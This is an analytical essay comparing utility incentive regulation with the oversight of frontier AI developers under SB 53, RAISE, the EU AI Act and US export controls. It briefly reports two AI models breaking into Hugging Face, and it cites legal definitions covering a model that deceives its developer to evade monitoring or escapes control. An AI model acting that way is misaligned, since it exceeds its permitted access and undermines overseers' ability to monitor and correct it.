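# Incentive regulation of utilities and the oversight of frontier AI developers

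## What the regulator does not know, and three ways of paying a utility

Under incentive regulation, a regulator sets a formula that ties a company's earnings to its costs or results, and lets the company decide how to respond. Governments use it mostly on utilities, which run electricity, gas, water and telephone networks. The main difficulty is that the company has private information about its costs, its risks and how hard it is trying, which the regulator knows only in part.

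Overseers of artificial intelligence face a similar problem. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, know far more about their models and precautions than any outsider does, and governments are now writing laws to oversee these companies. Utility regulators have worked on the problem for more than a century, and companies learned to profit from many of their schemes without delivering what the regulators wanted.

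### Why governments regulate a network

*Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, gives water mains, railway tracks and electricity-transmission lines as examples of natural monopolies, where a single firm controls a resource too expensive to duplicate. Without regulation, such a firm will typically charge too much and sell too little. But if a regulator makes a water company charge only its marginal cost, the cost of delivering one more litre, the company may not break even, because most of its expense lies in pipes already in the ground. Taxpayers then have to make up the loss.

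The regulator therefore wants a price that covers the firm's necessary costs and little more, so it has to know what those costs are. Much of the older theory assumed that it did. The MIT economist Paul Joskow (2014), in *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice*, describes textbook models in which a fully informed regulator could oblige the firm to keep its costs to the minimum. Real regulators have the firm's accounts, which show what the firm spent, but this may be well above what it needed to spend.

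### Two water companies

Terrain is one source of cost that managers cannot control. Ofwat's *Econometric base cost models for PR24* (2023), a consultation by the water regulator for England and Wales, lists network topography among the key drivers of the cost of supplying water, along with scale, treatment complexity and population density. Thames Water's *TMS Response to Econometric Base Cost Models for PR24 Consultation* (2023) explains that terrain can determine how much energy a company must use to pump water from source to tap.

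Suppose two companies serve towns of the same size, one flat and one hilly. If nobody makes an effort to save money, the flat company spends £100 million a year and the hilly one £120 million. Managers at either company can cut spending in two ways. Overhauling the pumping schedule and chasing leaks would save £18 million, but managers would want £4 million to put up with the trouble and unpopularity. Renegotiating a long list of small supply contracts would save another £2 million, and managers would want £1.5 million for the bother. With both jobs done, the flat company spends £80 million and the hilly one £100 million.

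If a company's accounts show spending of £100 million, the regulator cannot tell from them whether the company serves a hilly area and is run well or serves a flat area and is run badly.

Economists split this puzzle into two problems. In *adverse selection*, the regulator cannot tell a firm with an easy task from one with a hard task, so the flat company can pose as the hilly one and collect a hilly company's price. In *moral hazard*, the regulator cannot see how hard the firm tries, so it cannot pay for effort directly. The firm chooses its effort in response to the regulator's terms, whereas its terrain is fixed before those terms are set.

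A regulator can find hills on a map without knowing how much they add to a utility's costs. Ofwat's *Response to Common issues on expenditure allowances* (2025) records that Southern Water and South East Water wanted Ofwat's cost benchmarks changed, in part because of topography. They were among the five companies, out of 16, that took Ofwat's December 2024 price decisions to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), according to the CMA's *PR24 Final determinations summary*. CMA staff then built their own cost models. In the CMA's *Base Costs Modelling Working Paper*, an interim step towards its ruling, those models gave allowances 7.1% below Ofwat's across the whole sector. The two public bodies were studying the same industry but reached different estimates of what an efficient company needs.

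### Repaying costs, fixing the price, and sharing

One option is to repay the firm whatever it spends. The flat company then gains nothing by posing as hilly, because an audit reveals its costs and the regulator sets the price to match. This removes excess profit, but it also removes the reason to cut costs, because managers keep 0% of any saving (Joskow 2008, *Incentive Regulation and Its Application to Electricity Networks*). In the example, neither company does either job, and customers pay the higher costs that result.

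Joskow gives an example from Britain, which restructured its electricity industry in 1990. The company that balanced supply and demand on the transmission grid in England and Wales could at first pass the cost of balancing on to users, and that cost rose from about $75 million in 1990/91 to almost $400 million in 1993/94. After an incentive scheme began in 1994, the cost fell to about $25 million by 1999/2000. This is one company in a new market, and Joskow warns in the same article that researchers studying electricity reform struggle to separate the effects of privatisation, restructuring and incentives. He was also a director of National Grid, which ran the system, from 2000 to 2007. Still, a fall of that size is hard to attribute to anything other than the company having started to look for savings.

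The opposite approach is to fix the price in advance and let the firm keep the difference. Because managers now keep 100% of what they save, both companies do both jobs. But a regulator that cannot tell the companies apart must set the price at £100 million, since anything less would bankrupt a well-run hilly company and put the town's water at risk. The flat company also collects £100 million but spends only £80 million, so it keeps £20 million because it has no hills. Fixing the price therefore solves moral hazard but leaves the full cost of adverse selection, while repaying costs removes that cost but leaves moral hazard unsolved.

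Everything in between fits one formula, which Joskow writes as

R = a + (1 − b)C

where R is the revenue the regulator allows the firm, C is what the firm actually spends, a is a fixed sum set in advance, and b is the *sharing rate*, the fraction of any saving or overspend that the firm keeps or bears. Profit is R − C, which works out as a − bC, so each pound the firm saves adds b pounds to its profit. Full repayment means a = 0 and b = 0. A fixed price means b = 1, with a set at the efficient cost of the most expensive type of firm, here £100 million.

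In the middle case, b = 0.5 and managers keep half of each saving. They overhaul the pumps, since half of the £18 million saving is more than the £4 million of trouble it takes. Half of £2 million doesn't cover £1.5 million of trouble, so they leave the contracts alone. The hilly company then spends £102 million, and the regulator must set a at £51 million for it to break even.

| b | a (£m) | Company | Cost C (£m) | Revenue R (£m) | Profit (£m) | Customers of both pay (£m) |
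|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Flat | 100 | 100 | 0 | 220 |
| | | Hilly | 120 | 120 | 0 | |
| 0.5 | 51 | Flat | 82 | 92 | 10 | 194 |
| | | Hilly | 102 | 102 | 0 | |
| 1 | 100 | Flat | 80 | 100 | 20 | 200 |
| | | Hilly | 100 | 100 | 0 | |

Sharing is best for customers here, but only because of the numbers chosen. If each job saved £10 million and managers still skipped the second one at b = 0.5, customers would pay £210 million under sharing and £200 million under the fixed price. The general trade-off is that a higher b induces more effort but also leaves more unearned profit with whichever firm had the easy task.

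Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out the general version in 1986. In their model, the best scheme usually leaves some waste deliberately, because eliminating it everywhere would give too much profit to firms with inherently low costs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concludes that unnecessarily high costs do not prove that regulation is bad. A more useful lesson for someone designing a scheme is that reducing the regulator's uncertainty, for example by comparing similar firms, lets it strengthen incentives without giving away too much profit. Laffont and Tirole also showed that a regulator can do better still by offering a menu of contracts, because the firm's choice reveals what it knows.

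The evidence from telephone companies fits the theory. The Academy cites studies in which firms under fixed-price schemes charged lower rates on average, and reported higher profits, than firms under cost repayment. It cautions that some of the difference may arise because efficient firms have more reason to seek a fixed price.

Sharing is much older than the theory. Joskow notes that in 1855 England introduced a sliding scale for gas companies, with a base dividend of 10% that fell if the company raised its gas price above a set level. Until 1867, shareholders could lose under the scale but not gain, because a company that cut its price got nothing extra.

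### The three schemes in use

Under *rate-of-return regulation*, also called cost-of-service regulation, the regulator sets prices to cover the firm's costs plus an allowed return on its capital. This became the usual method for private electricity and telephone companies in the United States in the early twentieth century. American economists of the time knew about the English gas scheme but judged it poorly suited to industries whose technology and demand were changing fast. In a formal hearing called a rate case, the regulator adds up operating costs and depreciation, values the firm's capital, decides what return investors should earn, and divides the total among customers. In principle, this is close to b = 0. Apart from slack, its best-known weakness is that it encourages firms to over-invest in capital, because they earn a return on it.

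A *price cap* fixes prices or revenues by a formula for some years, and the firm keeps what it saves. The standard version is p₁ = p₀(1 + RPI − x), where p₀ is this year's price, p₁ next year's, RPI the rate of inflation, and x the yearly gain in productivity that the regulator expects. With inflation at 3% and x at 2%, the price may rise by 1%. From the mid-1980s price caps spread through Britain's newly privatised utilities and then to New Zealand, Australia, parts of Latin America and the American telephone industry. In a 2024 survey of American practice, Joskow recalls that William Baumol proposed them in 1982 to spare American telephone companies and their regulators the constant rate cases that inflation had caused. In Joskow's account, Stephen Littlechild, writing in 1983 about the privatisation of British Telecom, expected competition to make much of the regulation unnecessary. That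 competition did not arrive in electricity and water, so the regulator sets a new cap every five years or so. A firm that expects its savings to lead to a tighter cap has reason to cut costs less than it could (the ratchet effect).

Price caps also reward a firm for letting its service slip, since poor service costs less to provide. An *output-based scheme* addresses this by making the firm gain or lose money according to measured results, such as power cuts or pollution. A few American states began in the late 1980s with energy saving, where utilities had a plain conflict of interest, since helping customers use less electricity meant selling less of it. By 2017, 25 states had incentives of this kind. Britain went further with RIIO ("Revenue = Incentives + Innovation + Outputs"), which has governed local electricity networks since 2015, with a second version from 2023. Its outputs include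 reliability, safety, connection times, customer satisfaction and environmental impact.

Output-based schemes work only where somebody can measure the output. Laffont and Tirole found that a regulator who cares about quality should weaken the incentive to cut costs when quality is hard to verify and buyers cannot judge it before they pay. Frontier developers sell in an open market and keep every pound they save, as a firm does when b = 1, so they have a strong incentive to cut costs even though customers cannot inspect much of their safety work.

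### Why price caps still need the old accounts

Joskow has argued for two decades that regulators combine these schemes in practice, although textbooks present them as alternatives. Joskow (2006) wrote in *Incentive Regulation for Electricity Networks* that incentive regulation is "more a complement to than a substitute for" the traditional approach, and that it is harder to run in some ways.

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, used all three methods in its 2004 review of local electricity networks. It compared the 14 companies statistically to set targets for their operating costs, and let each company keep what it saved against its target. For capital, which cost roughly twice as much as operations, Ofgem valued the assets and allowed a return on them, much as an American commission would. It also set rewards and penalties for the number and length of power cuts.

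American rate-of-return regulation has also often worked like an accidental price cap, because prices stayed fixed until somebody asked for a new hearing. About a third of the electric utilities that Joskow studied went through no formal review between 1958 and 1972, and another third had only one. Those companies kept whatever they saved while their prices stayed fixed.

A price cap still depends on the older methods of measuring costs, because its formula only adjusts an existing price. To set the starting price and later reset it, the regulator must know what the firm spends and what its capital is worth. In 2022 Massachusetts renewed the incentive plan for the electricity company that serves Boston in an order of some 550 pages, of which about 450, by Joskow's count, dealt with traditional costing. The regulator also needs common accounting rules, a standard reporting form, and audits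 to check that firms follow both. American regulators spent much of the first half of the twentieth century developing these. No comparable set of accounts yet exists for the safety work of frontier developers, and a designer who starts with the reward formula skips the step that took longest in utility regulation.

### Gaming and falsification

Audits also matter because firms respond to the measure as well as to its purpose. Jamasb, Nillesen and Pollitt (2003), in *Strategic Behaviour under Regulation Benchmarking*, define *gaming* as behaviour that aims to raise profit without any real gain in efficiency. Some gaming changes only the reported figures. A firm whose regulator tests operating costs more strictly than capital costs can reclassify operating costs as capital. The line between the two is a matter of convention. Joskow observes that a firm may book a hammer that lasts five years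 as an operating cost and software that lasts three as capital. Other gaming changes what the firm does and wastes real resources, as when it delays savings or runs up costs just before a review.

Jamasb and colleagues also surveyed eight electricity regulators. Three reported that companies had tended to shift costs or assets from businesses open to competition into the regulated distribution business, where prices would cover them. The researchers add that deciding what counts as gaming takes judgement, because a regulator sees the effect but has to guess at the motive.

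All of this can be legal. Jamasb and colleagues distinguish it from "fraudulent or deceptive behaviour". It seems reasonable to treat fraud as the far end of the same scale, but the distinction still matters in practice. *Falsification* means reporting data that the firm knows to be untrue. A company that books tree-trimming as an investment because the rules are vague is gaming, while one that had 60 power cuts and reports 40 is falsifying. Better rules can prevent the misclassified tree-trimming but not the false report, which somebody has to discover and punish. The risk of falsification is greatest under self-monitoring, where the firm collects the data by which the regulator judges it.

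### The order of decisions

Anyone designing such a scheme has a series of choices to make, and the early ones limit the later ones. The first is how to influence the firm. A utility regulator controls the firm's revenue, and an overseer without that power must find something else that the firm wants or fears. The second is whether to reward spending, savings or measured results. The third is the baseline for rewards and penalties, which is the level of cost or performance expected of the firm. The firm usually knows better than the regulator where that level should be. The fourth is who collects the data and who checks it. Checking takes staff with enough skill and access to question what the firm tells them, and enough independence to act on the answer. The last is the size of the penalty. A large penalty attached to a number that nobody can check gives the firm a strong reason to improve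 the number, and falsifying it may be the easiest way to do so.

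## What overseers of AI developers can see, reward and punish

No government sets what a frontier developer may charge, so an overseer cannot influence the developer through its revenue as a utility regulator would. Laws and bills offer five other tools: permission to release a model, fines, protection from lawsuits, government contracts and certification. As of December 2026, overseers have powers over the first two, while the rest are mostly proposals or serve other purposes.

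| Lever | In force, December 2026 | Enacted for later, or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Permission or delay at release | The EU can restrict or withdraw a model; the US has used export controls to the same effect | New York will require a filing from January 2027; a US Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models |
| Fines | California and the EU | New York, from January 2027 |
| Protection from liability | None under California's or the EU's rules for frontier models | A California bill of 2025 |
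| Government contracts | US conditions on political neutrality | – |
| Certification | None under California's or the EU's rules for frontier models | A US bill with compulsory outside assessment |

Protection from liability would reward developers for meeting a set standard, because lawsuits against them after an accident would be weaker. California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed giving developers a legal defence if a state-approved private body had certified their models. New York's new law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, offers no such defence and leaves every existing right to sue in place.

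Governments also buy a lot of AI. An American executive order of July 2025 directed federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order shows that governments can use their purchasing to influence developers, though its standards have little to do with dangerous models. On certification, the GW Regulatory Studies Center describes a proposed federal law, the Great American AI Act, that would require developers to be assessed by an independent third party.

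An overseer can attach any of these levers only to something it can see, and that depends on what developers have to disclose.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). Brookings describes the strategy as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence that later regulation would need.

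The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

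A large developer has to publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what precautions follow, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. For each new model, it also has to publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details from these documents if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years.

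Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A large developer sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) notes that both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law.

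California defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring can count before anyone is harmed, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. A utility regulator can learn from hundreds of small power cuts, but California will hear about few of the equivalent near misses.

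SB 53 also lets developers write the standard by which the state judges them. Under the penalty section, in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can therefore limit its risk of a fine by promising little, or by rewriting its framework if it has promised too much, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. This is like letting a water company draft its own price formula. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, still makes a reasonable argument for the approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

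The law is weaker on checking whether developers comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group advocates a stronger federal law, but the bill's history supports its criticism. An earlier version, which CalMatters preserves, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Legislators dropped that requirement before passing the bill, though they kept protections for employees who report dangers.

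New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The framework, transparency report and internal-use summaries it requires are nearly the same as California's. Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that one has occurred. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further reporting rules. The office must approve any schedule other than quarterly for the internal-use summaries, whereas in California the developer decides.

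New York also comes closer to requiring a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the office's costs. The Act's list of items for the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not safety. The levy resembles utility regulation more closely, since Ofgem and Ofwat also recover their running costs from the companies they regulate.

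Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. The federal government may still override state laws. An executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. A bipartisan House draft would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators have their own draft. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. In the meantime, the GW Regulatory Studies Center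 expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard of the three states.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives its overseer, the European Commission's AI Office, more power to look inside AI developers. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 to models put on the market from then on (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), but the Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. A recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change these duties.

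Under the EU AI Act, developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their models' training content. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The public sees less of a developer's safety work than under SB 53, but the regulator can demand more. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the AI Office can request documents, then evaluate a model and demand access to it, then order corrective measures, and finally impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Office can evaluate models before release.

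The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter commit to giving the AI Office a safety framework and, for each model, a report on risks and safeguards. Meta declined to sign the code that summer, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signing brings a modest reward, because the Act allows the Commission to consider a developer's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

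The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after enforcement began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models is small, with 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that called the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. After two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face shortly before the new powers began, a leading EU lawmaker complained that Brussels had learned of it from a company blog post.

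### The voluntary American framework

Federal oversight in the United States is nominally voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which recounts these events, concludes that this oversight works as a licensing system in practice.

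This is the strongest use of any lever so far, and it took effect much faster than a fine could. But it has a serious defect as an incentive, because a penalty changes behaviour in advance only if the firm can tell what would trigger it. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Developers have learned that the government can stop a release, but they know less about which precautions would prevent that, so the threat may encourage good relations with officials more than good safety work.

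### What stays inside the company

Even with all these rules in force, developers keep a great deal of information private, most clearly about unreleased models. The state laws require a transparency report when a developer makes a model available to others, and the European duties apply to models on the market. A developer can therefore train a more capable model and use it internally for months before any public document describes it. The governments of California and New York receive a summary of the developer's assessments of that internal use, but the developer writes the summary. An outsider would struggle to tell from it how widely staff use the model, what systems the model can reach, or how often it has misbehaved.

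The developer usually chooses the evaluation tests, decides how hard to push the model in search of dangerous abilities, and writes the summary of results that the public sees. A report that a model failed to help with a weapon could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers gave up early.

None of these laws requires developers to report how much money, staff time or computing power they devote to safety, how quickly their models are improving, or how much AI is speeding up their research. Developers can see the last two in their own training runs well before they release a product.

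Overseers of AI developers face both adverse selection and moral hazard. A developer whose model is hard to make safe can describe it in the same reassuring terms as a developer whose model is harmless, and the overseer can't observe how carefully either of them tested.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Utility regulation developed around natural monopolies, so one objection to borrowing from it is that AI companies face plenty of competition. Lawyers have debated this in some detail.

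Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue for regulating the AI industry with tools from public-utility law, including rules that separate lines of business, requirements to serve all customers on equal terms, and rate regulation. They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Applications look competitive, but they run on a few models, which run in data centres belonging mostly to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those data centres depend on a handful of chip companies. Firms with that much control can charge too much, favour their own products and gather political influence. Narechania and Sitaraman reject the objection that AI changes too fast for this kind of regulation, because the basic structure of the industry is fairly stable and waiting gives the companies time to entrench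 themselves.

The claim that models themselves are a natural monopoly comes from Narechania's earlier work. The formal test is whether one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two firms sharing it:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

where C is the cost of production and Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts that the two firms would supply. Training a model costs a fortune and answering one more question costs very little, so a second developer appears to duplicate the expensive part, like a second set of water pipes. A popular model may also attract users whose data improve it, which attracts more users.

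Goldstein and Salib (2026) dispute each step in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They argue that training is cheap relative to the size of the market. They compare a training cost of perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5 with roughly $5 billion a year for running OpenAI's models and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025. In a market that large, several firms can afford the entry cost. They also think user data matter less now, because developers improve models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers.

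Goldstein and Salib's best evidence concerns companies just behind the leaders. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Less than two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a better model, V3, and reported a training cost of about $5 million. That figure leaves out the cost of the research behind V3, as they acknowledge, but training has clearly become cheaper. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of given ability halves every eight months. If the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century, they point out, a railway's rival could have built its line two years later for an eighth of the original cost. Prices for using the models have fallen too. OpenAI charged $10 per million units of input text for its o3 model and, about eight months later by their count, $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5.

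Goldstein and Salib have the stronger argument about models. Falling prices and a changing market leader are hard to reconcile with a natural monopoly, and price regulation would address a problem that customers do not seem to have. However, their reply does not cover the chip and cloud layers, so it does not answer that part of Narechania and Sitaraman's case.

How quickly competitors catch up also affects what overseers can achieve by delaying a release. Goldstein and Salib put the gap between the best models and free alternatives at about six months. If a developer earns most of its premium during those months, a 30-day delay takes away about a sixth of its lead, and the lost revenue may exceed any fine in the state laws. The gap also limits how long an overseer can keep a dangerous ability off the market, because another company may release it half a year later.

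### Why the information problem remains

Unlike the case for price regulation, the case for incentive-based oversight of safety doesn't depend on monopoly. Suppose a round of testing would cost a developer $20 million and reduce the expected harm from its model by $200 million, of which only $10 million would fall on the developer. A developer that considers only its own money will skip the tests, whether it is a monopolist or has ten rivals. A firm with rivals also has to worry that they will skip the tests and undercut it. Competition pushes developers to improve what customers can see and care about, such as price and ability, but it does much less to reduce harm to other people or encourage precautions that customers can't inspect.

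If the overseer knew these figures, it could order the tests. But it can't tell which models need them, and it can't easily tell thorough testing from superficial testing. Laffont and Tirole analysed the same problem, with cost in place of safety. Airlines are a useful comparison. Goldstein and Salib mention them as an industry that looks like a natural monopoly but turned out to be competitive. Even so, aviation authorities still certify aircraft and inspect maintenance.

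### How AI developers differ from utilities

The problem of private information therefore carries over from utilities to AI developers, as do the ways companies exploit it. Other conditions differ, and some of the differences make oversight harder to design.

A water company can spend more on maintenance without losing customers to the one in the next county, but a frontier developer that delays a model for further testing may lose sales to a competitor. A scheme that covers only some developers can therefore push business towards the others. But competition also gives an overseer several firms to compare, and makes early release valuable enough to serve as a reward.

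The harms that matter most may be rare and very large. Suppose a careless developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 0.2% chance, and an overseer starts out thinking that a particular developer is equally likely to be either. After five years without a catastrophe, the careless type would have had a 90% chance of such a clean record and the careful type a 99% chance. The overseer should now believe that the developer is careful with a probability of

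0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%.

A regulator of electricity networks can pay companies for reducing power cuts because power cuts are common enough to count. AI catastrophes are much rarer, so an overseer would learn almost nothing about a developer's safety from five years without one, and paying for their absence would mostly reward luck. The overseer has to reward something that happens more often, such as good test results or good handling of small incidents, but those measures may not track the real danger. Penalties after a catastrophe are also limited, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth.

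AI also changes much faster than a water network. British regulators set price controls for about five years at a time. If training costs halve every eight months, the cost of a given ability falls about 180-fold in five years, and a target set at the start would be meaningless by the end. California's law requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, and from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must advise annually on whether the definition of a frontier model needs updating. Even annual updates may be too slow, because a year is longer than the lead that Goldstein and Salib describe.

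A utility can't move its pipes and cables, but an AI developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another, or keep it out of a market whose rules it dislikes. The laws therefore cover developers that seek access to a market as well as those located in it. RAISE covers models developed, deployed or operating in New York, and the EU's strongest sanction is removal from its market. This gives regulators a good deal of influence if their market is large but very little if it is small. Controlling access does not work well once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

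The last difference is in who pays for rewards. When a regulator rewards an electricity company for reliability, customers who have no other supplier pay for it through their bills. AI overseers have no such captive customers. But they also have no duty to keep every developer in business. The water regulator had to cover the costs of a company serving hilly terrain to keep the town supplied, whereas an AI overseer can forbid a developer to release a model that is too hard to make safe.

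An overseer that wants to pay rewards has to get the money from taxpayers or developers. New York's levy covers only the cost of running its office. A larger levy could collect from every developer and reward those with the best results. Developers would then compete for money based on a measured score, which would give each of them more reason to game the score.

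## Rewarding what a firm spends

Under rate-of-return regulation, regulators usually set the return on a utility's capital somewhat above the company's cost of capital. Averch and Johnson's *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint* (1962) showed that such a company will use more capital than the cheapest method of production needs.

### The Averch-Johnson effect

Suppose a utility sells q units at price p, using labour L at wage w and capital K. Each dollar of capital costs r a year, which is the return that lenders and shareholders require. The company's profit is

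π = pq − wL − rK

The regulator caps the company's return on capital at s:

(pq − wL) / K ≤ s

A utility that cannot earn r cannot raise money, and nobody knows r exactly, so the regulator leaves a margin and sets s above r. When the company is up against the cap, pq − wL equals sK, and its profit becomes

π = (s − r)K

From then on, it can increase its profit only by owning more capital.

If the allowed return is 9.5% and the cost of capital is 7%, then, leaving depreciation aside, each extra $100 million of plant brings in $9.5 million a year and costs $7 million to finance, adding $2.5 million to annual profit. The 9.5% figure is close to the average return that American regulators approved for electric utilities between 1980 and 2022, according to *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025).

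Now suppose a substation overloads on hot afternoons. The utility could build a second one for $100 million, or pay nearby factories $5 million a year to use less power at those times. The payments are an operating cost, which customers repay without any markup, so the utility earns nothing from the cheaper option and builds the substation. Customers pay $9.5 million a year instead of $5 million. Of the extra $4.5 million, shareholders get $2.5 million and the other $2 million is waste.

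The general result compares marginal products. MPₖ is the extra output from one more unit of capital, and MPₗ the extra output from one more unit of labour. Production is cheapest when

MPₖ / MPₗ = r / w

To find what the regulated company does instead, attach a price λ to the cap, equal to the extra profit the company would make if the regulator let it earn one more dollar. The company then maximises

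pq − wL − rK − λ(pq − wL − sK)

Write MR for the revenue from one more unit of output. The best choice of labour satisfies MR × MPₗ = w, as it would without regulation. The best choice of capital satisfies (1 − λ) × MR × MPₖ = r − λs. Dividing the second condition by the first gives

MPₖ / MPₗ = r/w − [λ / (1 − λ)] × (s − r)/w

When the cap binds, λ lies between 0 and 1, so the last term lowers the right-hand side. The company keeps adding capital past the point where labour would be cheaper. If λ is 0.5 in the example, the company chooses its equipment as though capital cost 4.5% a year instead of 7%.

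When a regulator brings s closer to r, the company has to hold more plant before its return falls to the permitted level, because each further dollar of plant yields less than the last. University lecture notes titled *The Averch-Johnson Effect* therefore list the idea that a tighter cap shrinks the problem among the false conclusions about the model. If s equals r, the company no longer favours capital, but it also has no reason to keep any cost down. The notes also describe *gold plating*, in which a company buys overpriced or useless plant. This enlarges K without producing extra output that would push down the price.

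### The evidence

Early tests mostly supported the theory. *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry* (Courville 1974) compared a cross-section of power plants and reported strong confirmation. *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects* (Petersen 1975) found that costs and capital's share of them both rose as the allowed return approached the cost of capital, which the theory predicts.

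Economists now consider this evidence weak. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis note that most of the older studies compared different utilities instead of following the same ones over time, looked at single plants, or had small samples. The theory also assumes that the cap always binds, which was doubtful at the time. Joskow's study of 174 rate cases from 1958 to 1972 found that regulators tended to ignore excess earnings while prices were falling, according to *Regulated equity returns* by Rode and Fischbeck (2019).

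A better test became possible in the late 1990s, when many American states made utilities sell their power plants or move them to unregulated affiliates. The new owners kept whatever they saved on fuel. California's electricity crisis of 2000–2001 stopped other states from following, so their plants stayed under the old rules and could serve as a comparison. In *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, Cicala (2014) matched the deregulated plants with similar regulated ones nearby and estimated that deregulation cut the price plants paid for coal by 12%, saving about $1 billion a year. The price they paid for gas did not change, even though the same utilities had owned both coal and gas plants. Gas has public prices that regulators can check, whereas utilities buy coal under confidential contracts and can justify a high price by pointing to their location or equipment.

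Cicala also found some of the capital bias that Averch and Johnson had predicted. To meet limits on sulphur pollution, regulated plants more often installed scrubbers, while deregulated plants more often switched to low-sulphur coal. Scrubbers cost about $400 per kilowatt, when a whole coal plant cost $1,000 to $1,500.

The 12% figure, published in a journal in 2015, has not held up well. In *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, Han, Houde and colleagues (2021) repeated the analysis with methods that give less weight to extreme cases. They estimated 3% to 5% and could not rule out zero. The difference came from seven plants owned by Commonwealth Edison, an Illinois utility that had been paying several times as much for fuel as any other. About two-thirds of the fall in its fuel price came before it gave up the plants, largely because it had renegotiated a contract in 1992.

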